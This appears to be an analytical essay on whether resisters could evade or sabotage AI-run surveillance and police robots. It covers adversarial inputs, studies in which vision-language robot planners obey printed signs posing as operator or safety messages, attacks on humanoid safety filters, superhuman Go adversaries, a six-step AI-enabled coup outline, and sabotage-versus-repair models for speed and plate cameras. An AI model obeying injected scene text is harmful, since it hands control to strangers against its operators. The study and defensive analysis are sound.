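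A ruler would therefore try to control who can use the best AI, and Mythos shows how such control might start. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports giving defenders early access but raises the concern that a private company is choosing who can protect themselves. It also argues that such AI reduces the number of people needed to cause political disruption. A copy of the post describes a possible coup in six steps, in which a small group gets early access, finds weaknesses in important infrastructure, disrupts that infrastructure during a crisis, weakens public trust, claims authority through existing connections and takes advantage of the defenders' poor coordination.

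Resisters could follow much of the same path, but the first and fifth steps would be far harder. A ruler in full control could cut off their access to the best models and would already have removed most of their friends in government. The post predicts that competitors and eventually openly available models will catch up. That would help resisters only if the ruler hadn't repaired its systems in the meantime and couldn't stop better AI from spreading. One commenter, who identifies as a hacker, adds that the software flaw is rarely the decisive part of an attack, and that people with ordinary tools can already break into important systems.

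If Schneier's doubts are justified and public models are nearly as good as Mythos at finding flaws, resisters would benefit, because exclusive access would give a ruler less of an advantage. The speed of repair would then matter more. Anthropic also says that many public models can already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. A new ruler with a patchwork of old cameras and commercial robots could be quite exposed to attackers using these models. Five years later, with verified software, separate keys in every robot and the best AI searching for mistakes, the same ruler's systems might be nearly impossible to hack without inside help.

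Resisters who can't build or obtain better AI might turn to a foreign government that has it. That government could keep searching for flaws to exploit from beyond the reach of the ruler and any domestic ban. But it would act for its own aims. According to reports from Tehran, Israel watched through the city's cameras for years and used them to kill Iran's leaders when that suited its war plans.

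## Whether sensors and AI judgement can be deceived

Resisters who can't hack into a robot can still control some of what it sees, for example by walking past its camera or holding up a sign. In experiments, AI systems have made serious mistakes in such situations, including some that no human guard would make. But most of the experimenters could practise on the system or a copy of it, which resisters often could not do.

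### Why learned perception fails

Developers build software that recognises people by training it on millions of labelled pictures until most of its answers are right, rather than by writing down a rule. The software relies on whatever patterns happened to separate the pictures, and some of those patterns mean nothing to a human. It may also do badly on anything that rarely appeared in training.

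Tiny changes to a picture can mislead the software because it adds up so many small pieces of evidence. Suppose a program scores each picture by adding contributions from a million pixels, and reports a person whenever the score is above zero. A picture of a woman crossing a square during curfew scores 5. If each pixel's contribution shifts up or down by 0.00001 at random, the shifts nearly cancel out and typically change the score by about 0.01. If someone chooses every shift to lower the score, it falls by 10, to -5, and the program reports nobody. Real programs do more than add, but they often behave roughly like this when the changes are small. A camera system can therefore cope well with random noise and still fail on a deliberately chosen change of the same size.

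An adversarial input is the solution to a maximisation problem:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) over all *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

Here *x* is the original picture, *δ* is the change and *f* is the AI system, so *f*(*x* + *δ*) is the system's answer to the altered picture. The correct answer is *y*, and *L* measures how wrong the system's answer is. The size of the change is ‖*δ*‖, for instance the largest alteration to any one pixel, and *ε* is the limit on that size. The attacker looks for the change within the limit that makes the system as wrong as possible. The limit keeps the picture looking the same to a person. Without it, the attacker could swap in a different picture, which would fool people too.

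Resisters in the street can change only clothing and objects, not the pixels in an image. They don't control the distance, angle or lighting, so they need one change that works well on average across many views. Such a change is harder to find than one that works on a single image.

Other kinds of deception work differently:

| Deception | What the sensor records | Would it fool a human guard? |
|---|---|---|
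| Adversarial input | The real scene, including a change chosen to mislead the AI | Usually not |
| Spoofing | A false signal, such as a wrong satellite position | Often, if the guard relies on the same instrument |
| Concealment | Too little to go on, because the woman is behind a wall | Yes |
| Visual command injection | Legible writing, which the AI treats as an order | No, the guard would read it and ignore it |

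The formula doesn't fit visual command injection well, because the attack uses a sign, which is a large change that anyone can see. These signs threaten robots that run on vision-language models, which take in pictures and text together and can plan a robot's actions.

### Signs that robots obey

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, photographed a table with three baskets, some plastic fruit and vegetables, and a printed note. They asked three vision-language models to plan from the photographs where a robot arm should put the fruit, but no arm carried out the plans. Across 5,670 trials, they varied the note, the layout and the operator's command. The notes succeeded 27.0% of the time against GPT-4o, 29.4% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% against Qwen3-VL-32B. A note with a friendly greeting never had any effect.

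Ordinary-looking labels never worked. Notes written as if they came from an operator or a safety system worked between 57% and 80% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. More detailed commands did not protect the models. Notes that rewrote the sorting rule worked only when the operator's own command spelled out a rule, and then they worked 38% of the time against Gemini. This could be a problem for a ruler who plans to govern robots through detailed written policy.

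In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model mentioned the note in its explanation, so it had read the note and deferred to it. Samarakoon and colleagues attribute Qwen's resistance to inattention and think a more eye-catching note might overcome it. But judgement seems to have helped too. In their counts of cases where a model mentioned a note and either obeyed or rejected it, Qwen obeyed about 21% of the time, compared with 58% for Gemini and 77% for GPT-4o.

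Simple defences worked well. Telling the model to ignore writing in the scene prevented 75% to 100% of otherwise successful attacks, depending on the model, and asking the same model to check its plan prevented 85% to 100%. Software that blanked out all text before the picture reached the model stopped every attack, but a police robot needs to read number plates, street names and permits. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes two demonstrations with a real robot arm that ran on GPT-4o. The arm ignored a handwritten warning about wet paint in one, and in the other it refused a legitimate request because it mistook words in a nearby artwork for a warning. A filter that checked whether the text was relevant to the task handled both cases correctly.

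*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) studied drones and vehicles. The researchers used a program to search for signs that would deceive the model across many views of a scene, and tested the signs on pictures the search had not used. They also printed some signs and photographed them with a small robot car's camera. The table gives the share of trials in which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

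| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone choosing a roof to land on (image set) | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone looking for a police car (image set) | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Car choosing a manoeuvre (image set) | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead (real camera) | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
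| Robot car, sign beside its path (real camera) | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL also made mistakes when there was no sign, which makes its figures less impressive. In a flight simulator, the drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but a sign diverted it to a roof covered in debris in 92% of runs. With the robot car, GPT-4o's responses sometimes included a warning that driving on could cause a collision, but still instructed the car to proceed because of the text on the sign.

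An improvised sign would probably work less often. When Burbano and colleagues kept the best wording but gave the sign a plain appearance, the attack's success rate fell from 73% to 26% on the landing task, but only from 92% to 87% when the drone was looking for a police car. The attacker in their tests also knew the robot's task and standing instructions and could question the same AI model beforehand. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models might be much better at telling a sign from an order.

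### A harmless request that makes a robot crash

Deception can also exploit a robot whose sensors and AI are both working correctly. Many humanoids have a *safety filter*, a program between the planner and the motors that changes any movement likely to cause a collision. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, defeated seven such filters by giving the robot one extra task at the wrong moment. The extra task had to meet three conditions:

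Succ(*x*₀, *G*₁) = 1

Succ(*x*₀, *G*′) = 1

Succ(*T*(*x*₀, *G*′), *G*₁) = 0

The robot starts in state *x*₀, which includes its posture and the speed of its joints. *G*₁ is its original task and *G*′ is the extra one. Succ equals 1 if the robot completes a task and 0 if it fails, and *T* gives the robot's state after the extra task. The robot can complete either task from the starting state, but it fails the original task if it does the extra one first.

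The filters fail because they check only the next movement. Each has a setting for how quickly the robot must retreat from an obstacle. If the setting is too low, a fast-moving arm cannot stop in time. If it is too high, the filter requires a movement the motors cannot make, so it finds no safe option. In one case, raising the setting blocked the attack, but raising it further let the attack succeed again.

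Bao and colleagues found an attack on every filter in simulation. They then repeated one attack per filter on a real Unitree G1, the humanoid with the shared keys, and the robot failed each time. These tests used only the robot's upper body and a stationary obstacle. In scenarios already known to be vulnerable, their search program found 3,277 attacks and random guessing found 1,760. The ratio is 1.86, although they give it as three in their abstract. They don't know how common vulnerable scenarios are.

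This attacker knew the filter's settings, the positions of obstacles and the robot's next task. Such an attacker could not send tasks to a patrol robot that took orders only from its ruler, but resisters could send requests to one that answered calls from the public. As a simple precaution, Bao and colleagues suggest forbidding new tasks from interrupting ones already scheduled. Even a successful attack would only make the robot hit something or freeze.

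### Does greater skill bring robustness?

Improving AI may not eliminate such mistakes. The board game Go is a good test because programs play it far better than any human, and an opponent can attack them only by making legal moves. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary trained against KataGo, one of the strongest programs, that won more than 97% of their games. Amateurs could beat the adversary, but it won by luring KataGo into a blunder involving a large ring of connected stones. People can copy the method, and the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo in 2022, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023).

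KataGo learned by playing against itself. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about later experiments, its developer, David Wu, explains that rings of stones rarely appear in such games, so the program gets too little practice with them. Rings also have a huge number of variations. An adversary needs to find only one that KataGo misjudges, and practice against that one may not help with the others.

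Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Practice on known attacks.** KataGo trained on examples of the ring attack and then never lost to the original adversary. After further training, the adversary won 92% of games, using 8% as much computing power as the defence.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the program beat the earlier adversaries almost every time. A newly trained adversary still won 81% of games, with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program. When the program searched eight times as many positions per move, this adversary won only 4%, but another won 42% against a much deeper search.
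- **A different design.** Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. The original adversary won just 2.5% of games against it, and a retrained one won 78%.

Some Go programs have since adopted transformers. *ResTNet* (2024) uses them specifically to defend against such adversaries, and Tseng and colleagues report that a hybrid of the older design and a transformer was more robust but still vulnerable. KataGo has now moved to transformers too, which make fewer errors in complicated fights, according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*. That is a supplier's account of ordinary analysis, and better ordinary play would not show that the program could withstand an adversary trained to beat it.

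Skill alone didn't make these Go programs robust, and police robots work in a far messier world than a Go board. But a resister is in a much worse position than the Go adversaries, which could query the program they were attacking without limit and lose thousands of games without penalty. A resister has fewer chances to test an attack and can be arrested if it fails.

### How a ruler could respond

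The ruler could guard against disguises by combining readings from several kinds of sensor (*sensor fusion*), since a disguise that fools a camera may not fool a heat sensor or a radar. How much this helps depends on how many sensors must detect someone before the robot acts. Suppose a disguise has a 30% chance of fooling each of three sensors, each sensor wrongly flags 1% of innocent passers-by, and the sensors' errors are independent.

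| Sensors needed for an alarm | Chance that the disguised person evades | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| Any two | 21.6% | 0.03% |
| All three | 65.7% | 0.0001% |

If a ruler requires all three sensors to agree before the system acts, evasion is easier than with a single camera. Letting any one sensor trigger action makes evasion very hard but triples the false alarms. Requiring two out of three is a reasonable compromise, and a resister who had never tested the disguise would have poor odds against it. However, the sensors may not fail independently. Bao and colleagues cite a 2021 study that attacked a driving system's camera and laser scanner together. Extra sensors also do little against written commands.

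Tracking people over time also makes deception harder. If a disguise has an independent 90% chance of beating each camera, it will get someone past ten cameras only 35% of the time. Software that follows people from one picture to the next can also flag someone who vanishes halfway across a square. But more views don't always mean more independent chances of detection, since the sign in Burbano and colleagues' flight simulator kept working as the drone's height, angle and lighting changed. Recordings may be a bigger problem for resisters, because a ruler can search old footage with newer software and may identify people who escaped at the time.

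Retraining after each failure works well against a trick that stays the same, as the Go experiments showed. But *Position* (2025), a paper on defences against adversarial inputs, argues that each defence tends to address one kind of attack, while an attacker needs only one that still works. With unlimited practice, the Go adversaries kept finding new attacks, though resisters who can't practise would find far fewer. Retraining also requires the ruler to know about the failure. A crashed robot is easy to notice, but no alarm goes off when the cameras fail to detect a woman.

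Whether resisters can practise deceiving the robots depends partly on which AI model the ruler uses. If it is a commercial model, sympathisers abroad may be able to rent it and test tricks on it. If the ruler trains a secret model, resisters have to rely on tricks that worked on other models, which may not work on this one. Burbano and colleagues found that signs tuned to a single view succeeded 84% of the time on the views they were tuned for but only 48% on new ones, while signs tuned to many views stayed at about 71%. Those tests used the same AI model throughout, so they don't show whether the signs would fool a different one. Against the transformer-based Go program, an adversary trained on a different program won almost no games until it could retrain.

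Human reviewers would spot most of these tricks immediately and could stop a robot from obeying a cardboard sign or arresting the wrong person. But they normally see only what the software sends them, so they would miss anyone it failed to detect unless they watched the raw pictures, which would take an enormous staff. They could also defect, for instance by rejecting correct matches.

### Igloo White

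The United States tried to automate surveillance on a large scale during the Vietnam War. Operation Igloo White ran from January 1968 to February 1973 in southern Laos, where North Vietnamese soldiers and supplies moved south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Aircraft dropped sensors that picked up engine noise or ground vibrations. Other aircraft relayed the signals to a base in Thailand, where computers and analysts worked out where trucks were going so that bombers could attack them.

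In a story often told about the operation, the North Vietnamese triggered the sensors with recordings of trucks and hanging bags of urine, then drove through safely while bombs fell on empty jungle. Accounts disagree about how much this mattered. Those who doubt that it decided the outcome point out that the sensors were camouflaged and scattered over a vast area, which would have made systematic deception difficult. The North Vietnamese also had many alternative routes, large repair crews and replacement trucks from their allies.

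The United States struggled to tell whether its attacks were working. In a single year the Air Force claimed to have hit more trucks than American intelligence thought North Vietnam had. Supplies kept arriving, and in spring 1972 the North launched a major offensive with tanks. The explanation that seems better supported is that the network detected plenty of real trucks but still failed to stop the traffic. The routes, repairs and inflated claims would have undermined the campaign even without decoys. If decoys were responsible, however, Igloo White shows that people with cheap equipment can defeat an expensive sensor network.

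A modern ruler could check an alarm much more easily, by sending a drone with a camera to see what set it off. A city also offers fewer places to hide than the Laotian jungle. But it contains millions of innocent people, so its sensors have many more chances to raise a false alarm.

### What deception can achieve

Deceiving a robot usually only helps people evade it. A robot that fails to recognise someone is still following the ruler's instructions, but with false information. To capture it, resisters would need lasting control over its orders, which normally requires hacking its software or having help from an insider.

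Visual command injection comes closest to an exception, because the attacker can choose what the robot does. Resisters might trick a drone into landing on a roof where they are waiting to capture it. That wouldn't give them control of the rest of the fleet, and the ruler could prevent much of this by requiring a signed order for any unusual action. A trick that worked on every copy of a model could cause wider trouble, but resisters would still have to put a sign in front of each robot.

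False alarms can degrade the system without anyone evading it. The Metropolitan Police's 12 false alerts from over three million faces amount to about four per million. In a city where five million people each passed 20 cameras a day, that rate would produce 400 false alerts daily. If each robot could check 20 alerts a day, 20 robots could handle them. If resisters made false alerts a hundred times more common, there would be 40,000 a day, enough to occupy 2,000 robots. About 83 people working eight-hour shifts could review that many alerts at a minute each.

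The ruler could require a closer match before sending a robot, but the cameras would then miss more of the people it wanted to catch. It could instead leave the cameras as they were and let the robots detain everyone they flagged. Many of the 40,000 people stopped each day would then be loyal citizens on their way to work. Detaining them would make them angry and, if the economy still depended on human labour, the lost working hours would harm it.

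## Whether sabotage of cameras and robots can outpace repair

Breaking a camera takes no knowledge of its software, so far more people can do it than can deceive or hack one. But the damage is usually limited to one location and lasts only until a crew repairs it. Saboteurs can disable a whole network only if they keep breaking devices faster than the owner fixes them. French protesters came fairly close in 2018 and 2019. Americans who attacked number-plate cameras in 2026 broke a tiny share of them, but officials decided to switch off or remove many more.

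### France's speed cameras

In July 2018 the French government lowered the speed limit on two-lane rural roads from 90 to 80 kilometres an hour. Around 70% of the population opposed the change, according to a pollster cited by CNN, and it helped set off the yellow-vest protests that began on 17 November. Many protesters attacked the country's fixed speed cameras, of which there were about 3,200. By January 2019 they had damaged 60% of them, an interior ministry spokesman told CNN. In Vaucluse, in the south-east, they had put more than 90% out of service.

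Official estimates of the damage to France's speed cameras kept rising. The Connexion's *France speed camera damage 'cost €660m and death rise'* reports that the interior minister gave a figure of 75% on 1 March. The Local's *Dozens of France's new 'invincible' speed cameras have already been vandalised* reports that ministers at one point put it at about 80%.

These figures seem to count every camera that protesters had damaged since the campaign began, including any that crews had since repaired, so fewer would have been out of action on any one day. Much of the damage was also minor. In December the broadcaster Europe 1 estimated that about half the cameras had been out of service at some point, but that protesters had destroyed only about 300.

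A minor repair to a camera cost about €500 and a full replacement €60,000 to €80,000. The French road safety agency put the total repair bill at €60 million and the lost income from fines at €300 million. The Connexion reports higher loss figures from the finance ministry, €209 million in 2018 and perhaps €455 million in 2019. On either estimate, France lost several times more in uncollected fines than it spent on repairs. A ruler using cameras to enforce a curfew wouldn't miss the fines, but might worry much more about the gaps in surveillance.

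In the summer of 2019 the French government began to install a new camera model on posts four metres high, which was supposed to be vandal-proof. Vandals soon damaged eight of the 14 in Aude, in the south, and three of the six planned for Savoie, in the Alps. The national rate was probably lower, since reporters tend to pick out the worst places, but the stronger design didn't stop the attacks.

People disagree about whether the damage caused more road deaths. In February 2019, 37 more people died on French roads than in February 2018, a rise of 17.1%, and President Emmanuel Macron blamed the broken cameras. The official road safety observatory thought drivers had stopped paying attention because the rules seemed suspended. Laurent Carnis, a road safety researcher, had no doubt that the destruction had made accidents worse, but said that measuring its effect would require accounting for everything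 else that influences them. That February was exceptionally sunny, for example, which may have brought out more cyclists.

Over a longer period, however, deaths fell. *Lowering the speed limit to 80 km/h* (2020), an evaluation by the French public agency Cerema, found 331 fewer deaths on the affected roads in the 18 months to December 2019 than in the reference period, 2013 to 2017, while deaths on other roads stayed about the same. Average speeds fell by 3.3 kilometres an hour and remained lower while protesters were wrecking the cameras. Cerema was evaluating the limit rather than the loss of the cameras, so deaths might have fallen further if the cameras had worked.

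Public support for the speed limit rose from 30% in April 2018 to 48% in June 2020. Many drivers may have slowed down out of habit, or because they came to think the rule was sensible. If the cameras enforcing a hated curfew stopped working, a ruler could expect much less voluntary obedience.

### A race between damage and repair

Suppose that saboteurs disable each working device at a rate of *a* per day and that each repair takes *R* days. If *s* is the share of devices out of action, saboteurs disable *a*(1 − *s*) of the network each day and crews restore *s*/*R* of it. The outage stops growing when these two amounts are equal, which happens at

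*s* = *aR* / (1 + *aR*)

The share of cameras out of action depends only on *aR*, the rate of attack multiplied by the repair time, so a ruler gains as much from halving the repair time as from halving the rate of attack. When 60% of cameras are out, *aR* is 1.5. If repairs took 30 days, saboteurs would have to hit each working camera about once every 20 days, or about 64 cameras a day across France.

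That is an upper estimate of what the French protesters achieved by January, because the 60% counts every camera damaged at least once, including any that had since been repaired. To reach that total in the 54 days to 10 January, protesters needed to disable about 1.7% of the working cameras each day. If repairs took 30 days, attacks at that rate would eventually keep about a third of the network out of action, and slower repairs would raise that share.

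The formula also assumes that repair time doesn't depend on how many devices are broken, but crews and spare parts can run out. In a network of 3,200 cameras where saboteurs disable 5% of the working ones each day, crews who can fix 64 cameras a day will hold the outage at 60%. If they can fix only 20 a day, the backlog will grow until 87.5% of the cameras are out. A ruler would therefore want spare cameras and more repair capacity than a normal day requires.

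### Flock's cameras in the United States

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, makes cameras that read number plates and record details such as a car's make and colour. Police can search the records to see where a driver has been. Anderson (2026), in *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*, reports that the American broadcaster NPR reviewed local news and found vandalism of the cameras in at least 36 states.

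Published camera totals differ, partly because the network was growing and partly because some counts include other makes. SlashGear's *Why People Keep Attacking & Vandalizing These Specific Traffic Cameras* gave more than 80,000 Flock cameras in March. Flock puts the number at 120,000, according to a CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *Flock Cameras Are Being Destroyed Across the US*. By August, DeFlock, a campaign group that maps plate readers, had found more than 130,000 of all makes. Whittaker (2026), in *Vigilantism comes for Flock*, attributes at least 135,000 to Flock alone but links to DeFlock's map, so that total probably includes other makes.

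Counts of the damage are much rougher. Random Chaos' *Vigilantes Take Vice Grips to Flock Cameras as ICE Backlash Spreads* gave an early tally of at least 25 cameras destroyed in five states since April 2025. Whittaker reports that by September 2026 people were cutting cameras down almost daily, and mentions attacks in more than 50 "regions", which may not be states. The national figures date from August and early September, but the attacks continued. In November, DeFlock The USA's *St. Louis County Flock Camera Theft Raises Bigger Questions* (2026) reported charges against a man accused of stealing several cameras in Missouri.

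The number of states shows how widely the attacks spread, but it is a poor measure of how many cameras were out of action. The table uses a loss of one camera a day for the United States and compares it with a 60% outage in France. Both columns are based on a repair time of 30 days.

| | France, with 60% out at once | United States, with one loss a day |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 3,200 | 135,000 |
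| Successful attacks per day | 64 | 1 |
| *aR* | 1.5 | 0.0002 |
| Devices out of action | 1,920 | 30 |
| Share out of action | 60% | 0.02% |

One successful attack a day may well be too low an estimate, since vandals damaged dozens of cameras around Dallas alone in six months. But even ten a day would leave about 0.2% of the network out of action, and disabling 60% would take 2,700 a day. Police in Florida estimated the damage to two camera poles at $10,000. At $5,000 each, losing one a day would cost about $1.8 million a year, a modest sum for Flock, which investors value at more than $8 billion.

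Some local networks lost a far larger share of their plate readers than the national network, which barely changed. On 1 August thieves took all eight readers belonging to the police in Winona, Minnesota, so for a while the department had none to record drivers there. In Lorain County, Ohio, vandals damaged or destroyed four of the sheriff's 15 readers, according to Axios' *Northeast Ohio's Flock fight escalates*.

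Slashdot's *Flock Camera Vandalism Continues Around America, While 100 Communities Reject ALPRs* reports that Winona's police noticed the theft only after an officer realised that the cameras had sent no alerts for 24 hours. The time it takes to notice a fault is part of *R*, but a ruler could reduce that time to seconds by having every device send a regular signal and raising an alarm when one is missed.

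### How many saboteurs a campaign uses up

If each act of sabotage carries a probability *q* of capture, a saboteur commits about 1/*q* acts on average, including the one that leads to arrest. A campaign of *A* acts a day therefore loses *qA* people a day and must recruit as many replacements. The table shows how many saboteurs would be arrested each year in a campaign that kept 60% of each network out of action, if repairs took 30 days and every attack succeeded.

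| Chance of capture per act | Average acts per saboteur | Arrests a year, French network | Arrests a year, American network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 230 | 9,900 |
| 5% | 20 | 1,200 | 49,000 |
| 20% | 5 | 4,700 | 197,000 |
| 50% | 2 | 11,700 | 493,000 |

A large protest movement could probably bear the French losses in the top two rows. In the United States, more than 25,000 people registered for DeFlock's lawful week of action in August. If all of them had turned to sabotage, with a 5% chance of capture per act, they could have kept 60% of the cameras down for about six months before police arrested them all.

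The value of *q* is unknown. A Virginia man admitted destroying 13 cameras, according to Gadget Review's *Across the US, Citizens Destroy Flock Cameras in Bold Strike*. According to Random Chaos, this took six months, and the surviving cameras helped to track him down. His case alone would suggest a *q* of about 8%. But journalists mostly hear about the people whom police catch, and others may have broken one camera, stopped, and never been caught.

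Cameras can help police catch the people who attack them. In Ohio, police arrested a man over a Flock camera that came down on 13 June. WCHO's *Grand Jury Declines Felony Charges For Flock Camera Vandalism* (2026) reports that they identified him using footage from other Flock cameras, along with data from a shop's rewards account and official photographs of drivers. WCPO's *Federal charges dropped for man accused of vandalizing Flock camera*, citing the criminal complaint, mentions only privately owned cameras nearby. Plate readers also contributed to an arrest in West Virginia. In Michigan, one camera recorded a suspect's car and number plate at the time of the damage, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Americans are destroying license-plate cameras as surveillance backlash grows*.

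If working cameras catch saboteurs, *q* should fall as a campaign disables more of them. Suppose the risk is 20% per act when every camera works and falls in proportion to the share still working. With 60% of the cameras out, it would be 8%. The first saboteurs would face the highest risk, so a ruler would have a strong reason to crush a campaign in its first weeks.

Publicity can draw more people into sabotage, but it can also help police arrest them. A police intelligence centre in Colorado warned that videos of people destroying cameras were encouraging others to do the same, according to 404 Media's *The Government Is Monitoring Anti Flock TikTok and Instagram Accounts*. The centre was also watching the accounts that shared these videos, so anyone who posted one was giving the police evidence.

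Investigations also take time. Police arrested the Ohio suspect 47 days after the damage, long enough for someone who acted once a week to attack six more cameras. AI that could search all the footage within minutes might remove most of that delay.

### Cancelled contracts and a reluctant grand jury

By August at least 100 American cities had switched off their plate readers or cancelled contracts with Flock or similar companies, according to DeFlock. Los Angeles police let their Flock contract lapse in July, citing "serious concerns" about privacy and civil liberties. At the end of August, Florida became the first state to order Flock cameras off state roads (Herrington, 2026, *Florida Becomes First State to Remove Flock Cameras From State Roads*). *Florida to Take Down Flock Camera on All State Roads* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that the order covered about 700 cameras and that the governor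 of Texas had halted funding for Flock programmes.

Public opinion moved the same way. Whittaker cites a poll in which more Americans opposed police use of plate readers than supported it, though a majority had favoured it a year earlier.

Saboteurs taking down one camera a day would need almost two years to match the number Florida took down with one order. Flock could also replace the cameras they broke, but it can't put cameras back where the state has banned them.

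Sabotage and lawful opposition grew over the same months, so the timing can't show which influenced officials. Officials mostly gave privacy and police misuse as their reasons. Florida's transport department cited both, along with the rapid spread of the cameras, according to FOX 13 Tampa Bay's *Flock cameras must be pulled from Florida state roads within 30 days* (2026). Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) describes an Ohio officer who used the system more than 40 times to track a former partner. At least 50 officers across the country have faced charges or accusations of misusing plate readers, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports.

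Flock made concessions to address the same problem. It cut data storage from 30 days to seven and required officers to enter a case number with each search. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, also called for a national compromise as vandalism and protests continued, according to KOTA's *Flock Safety CEO calls for national 'compromise' amid camera sabotage* (2026).

Officials are unlikely to admit giving in to vandals, so their stated reasons don't show whether they did. Whittaker thinks that some police departments took the destruction as a sign of what residents wanted. It also attracted attention, and one video of a wrecked camera in Florida had 980,000 views. But Cleveland extended its contract for about 100 readers by six months in July, after a heated council debate, and later invited bids for a longer one. A good test would compare towns that had plenty of sabotage but little lawful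 campaigning with towns that had the reverse. Without that comparison, the most likely explanation is that scandals and lawful pressure mattered most, and that sabotage helped by keeping the cameras in the news.

Sympathy for the saboteurs may have influenced the courts too. WCHO reports that the grand jury in the Ohio case declined to indict the suspect, despite what prosecutors called strong evidence. The court records that WCPO examined show that the charges were dismissed on 17 August but give no reason, and prosecutors could file them again. If grand juries often refused to indict, *q* would stay the same, but arrests would remove fewer people from the campaign.

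An unaccountable ruler could close almost all these routes. Langley says people with concerns should take them to their city council, but such a ruler need not allow councils that can say no. Nor would it have to allow independent grand juries, state governors who disagree with it or newspapers that expose police misuse. In Crystal, Minnesota, a man protests by holding a sign in front of a Flock camera's lens, which he can do only because the police leave him alone.

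If a ruler could ignore public opinion, saboteurs could still cause outages and repair bills, and perhaps show other opponents that they were not alone. A campaign that disabled 0.02% of the cameras would achieve very little, but one on the French scale would still disable a large part of the network. More people might join in because they would have no lawful alternative, though harsher punishments would deter many of them.

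### Robots that guard and repair one another

A ruler with repair robots could greatly shorten the repair time, *R*. If saboteurs disable 5% of working devices each day, cutting *R* from 30 days to one reduces the share of the network out of action from 60% to about 5%.

However, saboteurs can damage the repair robots too. If these robots are attacked as often as the other machines, then when half the network is down, half the repairers are down as well and repairs take twice as long. The share of the network out of action is now *aR*, where *R* is the repair time when every repairer is working. Once *aR* passes 1, the whole network eventually fails.

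| *aR* | Share out if safe outside crews do the repairs | Share out if the machines repair one another |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.8% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 47% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 100% |

Mutual repair works almost as well as repair by outside crews against light attacks, but it collapses under attacks heavy enough to cause a 60% outage with outside crews. If repairs take one day, saboteurs would have to hit every working machine about once a day to cause that collapse, which seems hopeless. Running out of spare parts would endanger the ruler more, because *R* would then rise for every machine at once. The ruler could protect the repair robots by keeping them in guarded depots, but many machines would then depend on a few buildings.

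Robots could also raise *q*, the chance that an attack ends in an arrest. American police drones can already fly themselves to the scene of some emergencies, and a ruler's drone might reach a broken camera within minutes and follow anyone running away. A campaign that keeps a share *s* of *N* devices out of action loses *qsN*/*R* people a day, where *R* is the repair time in days. If robots raised *q* from 5% to 50% and cut *R* from 30 days to three, keeping 60% of the French cameras down would lead to 320 arrests a day instead of about three, which few movements could survive for long.

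It's harder to predict how robots would affect *a*. A patrol robot moves and may be armed, so it is a much more frightening target than a camera on a pole. But many people who would never attack a police officer might be willing to break a machine. After the arrest in West Virginia, Facebook users jokingly offered the suspect alibis. Someone accused of wounding police officers would probably get far less sympathy.

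That sympathy might not last if sabotage hurt bystanders. A Tennessee sheriff's office accuses one man of shooting four cameras, including one near a church with worshippers inside. Sabotaging robots could be more dangerous, since a damaged machine might fall on someone or fire its weapon by mistake.

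## How much depends on power, communications and data centres

Thousands of robots may depend on the same power supply, communication link, data centre or control room, just as they may depend on the same repair depots. Any such facility or link is a *chokepoint*. In Israel in 2023 and the Gulf in 2026, attackers who hit a few chokepoints put far more equipment out of use than they destroyed. But Hamas had thousands of fighters and Iran had a national arsenal. Neither would have known where to strike an AI that ran on computers all over the world.

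### Thousands of machines, a handful of dependencies

Sharing facilities saves money but makes more machines depend on the same site. One control room needs fewer operators than fifty. The largest AI models run in data centres because they need far more computing hardware than a patrol robot can carry. A single database of wanted faces is easier to keep current than a copy in every camera.

Suppose a ruler has 1,000 patrol robots, and each works 95% of the time, independently of the others. About 950 will be available on a typical day, and practically never fewer than 900. But all of them need the same electricity supply, network, data centre and control room. If each of these works 99% of the time, also independently, all four work at once only 96.1% of the time. For the other 3.9%, or about 14 days a year, no robots patrol at all, however many the ruler buys.

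A second copy of each facility would cut the 14 days to about three and a half hours if the copies failed independently, but they often don't. Two control rooms may use the same cable, or two data centres the same power station, and the owner may not notice this until both stop.

Armies also have chokepoints, such as headquarters and fuel depots. But a police officer whose radio dies can still see a woman crossing the square during curfew and decide to stop her. A robot that relies on a distant computer to recognise her can't do this once it loses its connection.

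### What a robot should do when nobody answers

The ruler could let robots act alone when they lose contact. They would then depend less on the network, but the ruler would have less control over them, because a robot out of contact can't receive a new order or a command to stop.

One compromise is to let a robot act alone for up to *T* hours during an outage. An outage of *D* hours then leaves it idle for *D* − *T* hours, or for no time if *T* is longer than *D*. But the robot may also keep following a cancelled order for up to *T* hours.

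| Time a robot may act alone | Time idle in a 12-hour outage | Longest it might follow a cancelled order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 hours | None |
| 2 hours | 10 hours | 2 hours |
| 12 hours | None | 12 hours |
| 30 days | None | 30 days |

A ruler who mostly fears sabotage would choose a long limit, and one who mostly fears a faulty update or a rebellious commander would choose a short one. Dictators face a similar choice with human officers. A dictator who discourages initiative in order to prevent coups may end up with units that wait for instructions in an emergency.

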